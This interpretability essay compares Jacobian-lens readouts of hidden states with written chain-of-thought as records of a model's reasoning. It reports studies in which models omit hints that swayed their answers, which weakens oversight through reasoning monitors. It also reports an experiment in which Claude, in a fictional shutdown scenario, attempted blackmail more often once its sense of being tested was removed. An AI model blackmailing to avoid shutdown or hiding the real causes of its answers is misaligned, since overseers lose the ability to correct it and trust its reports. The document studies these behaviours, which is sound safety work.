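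The same count did enter J-space when the question required it. When asked how long a line was, Claude answered 46, and the swap changed the answer to 65. When asked for only the first letter of the number, Claude answered "F", and the swap changed the answer to "S", the first letter of "sixty". Numbers appeared in the lens's output at even more positions with the first-letter question, although Claude never wrote one. The results were similar across 11 passages.

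Writing fluent Spanish also bypasses J-space, as the earlier swap of "Spanish" for "French" showed. The broader set of swaps, such as France for China in a question about a capital, failed in most trials at normal strength, so changing the readable word often did not redirect the answer. A reader of the lens's output could therefore miss a cause even when the lens works well on other questions.

### Why low variance doesn't mean low importance

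Variance measures how much the numbers in a hidden state change from one text to another, not how much those changes affect the output. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is either 10 or −10, but no later layer uses it. The second is either 1 or −1 and determines whether the model answers "yes" or "no". Their variances are 100 and 1, so the number that determines the answer accounts for only about 1% of the total variance.

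J-space seems to have some of this character. Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using the lens, by averaging hidden states from prompts such as "Tell me about [subject]". The J-space part of each vector typically contained only 6–7% of its variance. They then asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, while they tried to change its choice. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part brought the new word into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder.

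When the researchers passed different vectors through the feed-forward part of the next layer, J-lens vectors from the middle layers produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random vectors did. This suggests that a small J-space component can have a large effect on later layers. The measurement is approximate because the researchers passed in each vector alone, whereas a real hidden state contains many components.

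Naming a word is also the task on which J-space should do best, because the Jacobian lens is designed to find directions that affect which words the model outputs. The two-hop questions are a fairer test, and the J-space part had more effect than the remainder there too. It had almost no effect on line breaks. On present evidence, J-space covers much of what decides the answers to some reasoning questions but very little of what decides where a line ends, and a single percentage for the whole network would hide this difference.

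### Word problems with J-space removed

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-lens vectors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept much more of its accuracy on GSM8K if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. They think the model depends less on J-space when it writes because the text stores results that J-space would otherwise need to hold.

If three boxes hold four pens each and someone gives away five pens, a model that answers 7 directly needs to hold 12 in its hidden states until it subtracts the 5. If it writes "3 × 4 = 12" first, the 12 stays in the text even when J-lens vectors are removed in the middle layers. The lower layers can still read it, and only the subtraction remains.

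The experiment's design could also explain part of the result. The researchers left in place the vectors for the ten tokens that the intact model was most likely to output next. This protects the vector for 12 when the model is about to write "12", but when it is about to answer directly, the rule protects the vector for 7 and probably not the one for 12. The written version may therefore do better partly because the experiment removes less of what it needs. Writing also gives the model more forward passes, and so more chances to recover from the removal.

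A cleaner test would put the finished step "3 × 4 = 12" in the prompt and ask only for the final number. The rule would then protect 7 with or without the written step, so any remaining advantage would have to come from the text. Researchers could also change the 12 to 13. If the model relies on the written step, it should now answer 8. They could also replace the written steps with dots, which provide extra positions but store no results. If dots helped just as much, written results would not explain the advantage.

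The storage explanation is still plausible. In the earlier research on problems with linked variables, models worked out most intermediate results while writing, and DeepSeek V3's results appeared just before the positions where it wrote them. But the GSM8K result alone doesn't show that the text took over from J-space.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. To test this, researchers often add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably affected its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

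A model's written reasoning often omits what influenced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes work by Turpin and colleagues in which cues pushed models towards wrong answers and lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed justifications for these answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

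The text can also contain steps that the model doesn't follow. A model might write "3 + 5 = 9, and twice that is 16". The answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the 9, so the model must have used the correct sum without writing it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* says that silent corrections like this are frequent in multi-step maths problems, where models can draw on memorized knowledge. Claude gave a similarly misleading account of adding 36 and 59, saying that it carried the 1 when its circuit had worked differently.

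These problems also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a study in which a model could answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and justify each answer. It also describes cases where the written reasoning contains nothing false but omits an important part of the decision.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It tested eleven models with hints that they had to decode, for example by multiplying large numbers. For every combination of model and hint type, the rate of following a hint without mentioning it was at most 0.30, even when the model could have decoded the hint without writing anything. Nobody had told the models to hide their reasoning, so the result may not apply to a model that tries to.

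The figures of 20% and 0.30 can describe the same behaviour if they count different things. Suppose a model sees 100 questions with hints, follows 30 of the hints and mentions 6 of those. It has mentioned 20% of the hints it used. It followed the other 24 silently, which is a rate of only 0.24 across all 100 questions. The rate of silent use can therefore be low even when the record omits most of the hints that mattered.

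Whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint also depends on how the hint is given. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared explicit and implicit statements of what someone wants. In one version of the experiment, which used a directive system prompt, models were clearly more likely to follow a cue without recording it when the cue was implicit, in 26 of 30 comparisons. No single percentage describes how faithful written reasoning is, just as none describes the coverage of J-space.

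### Judging both records by the same tests

If a hidden word counts as a reasoning step only when changing it changes the answer, a written step should have to pass the same test, even though people can read it easily. Researchers can change a written 8 to a 9, just as they can swap a hidden "spider" for "ant". *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, for example, adds errors to written reasoning and checks whether the model's continuation follows them. Researchers can also delete written steps, which is comparable to removing J-lens vectors.

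By this standard, the two records have similar faults. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens's output while Claude continued a Spanish passage, but swapping it had no effect on the continuation. A written error that the model silently corrects likewise has no effect on the output. Both records can also omit a cause, such as the number of characters in a line or a hint in the prompt. One difference is that a written sentence can state a reason that played no part, while a lens only lists words, and the reader has to infer how they connect.

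Researchers can sometimes compare the two records directly. Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. While Claude was reading the scenario, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". In 71% of runs, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for these words and related ones, that share fell to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Both records therefore contained something that affected Claude's behaviour, but it was missing from the written reasoning in over a quarter of runs.

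In another experiment, the lens suggested an objection that the text usually didn't contain. The researchers asked Claude to choose between two options and started its reply with the one it liked less. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens's output, yet Claude still argued for the less-liked option in 88% of cases. The researchers didn't test what happened when "BUT" was removed, so we can't tell whether the objection had any effect by the standard applied to written steps.

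An incomplete record can still be useful. The hybrid models of Zou and colleagues took 170 to 183 continuous steps per problem, all hidden from an outside reader. Another model, given only the visible text, predicted whether their answers were correct. Its predictions were about as accurate as those it made for agents that wrote everything out, and sometimes more accurate. The text therefore contained good clues about whether an answer was correct, but it may not have contained the reasoning, because a reader can often judge an answer without knowing how the model found it.

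Text is most clearly the better record when a problem needs more sequential steps than one forward pass can provide. A model that can't decode a hint in its layers has to write at least some intermediate results, and its final answer then depends on them. The text may still be misleading about why the model used the hint, but it can't leave out every step. This advantage shrinks as models learn to do more in a single pass. GPT-6 Astra can already answer some four- and five-hop questions without writing out any steps, and for those a reader can only examine the hidden states.
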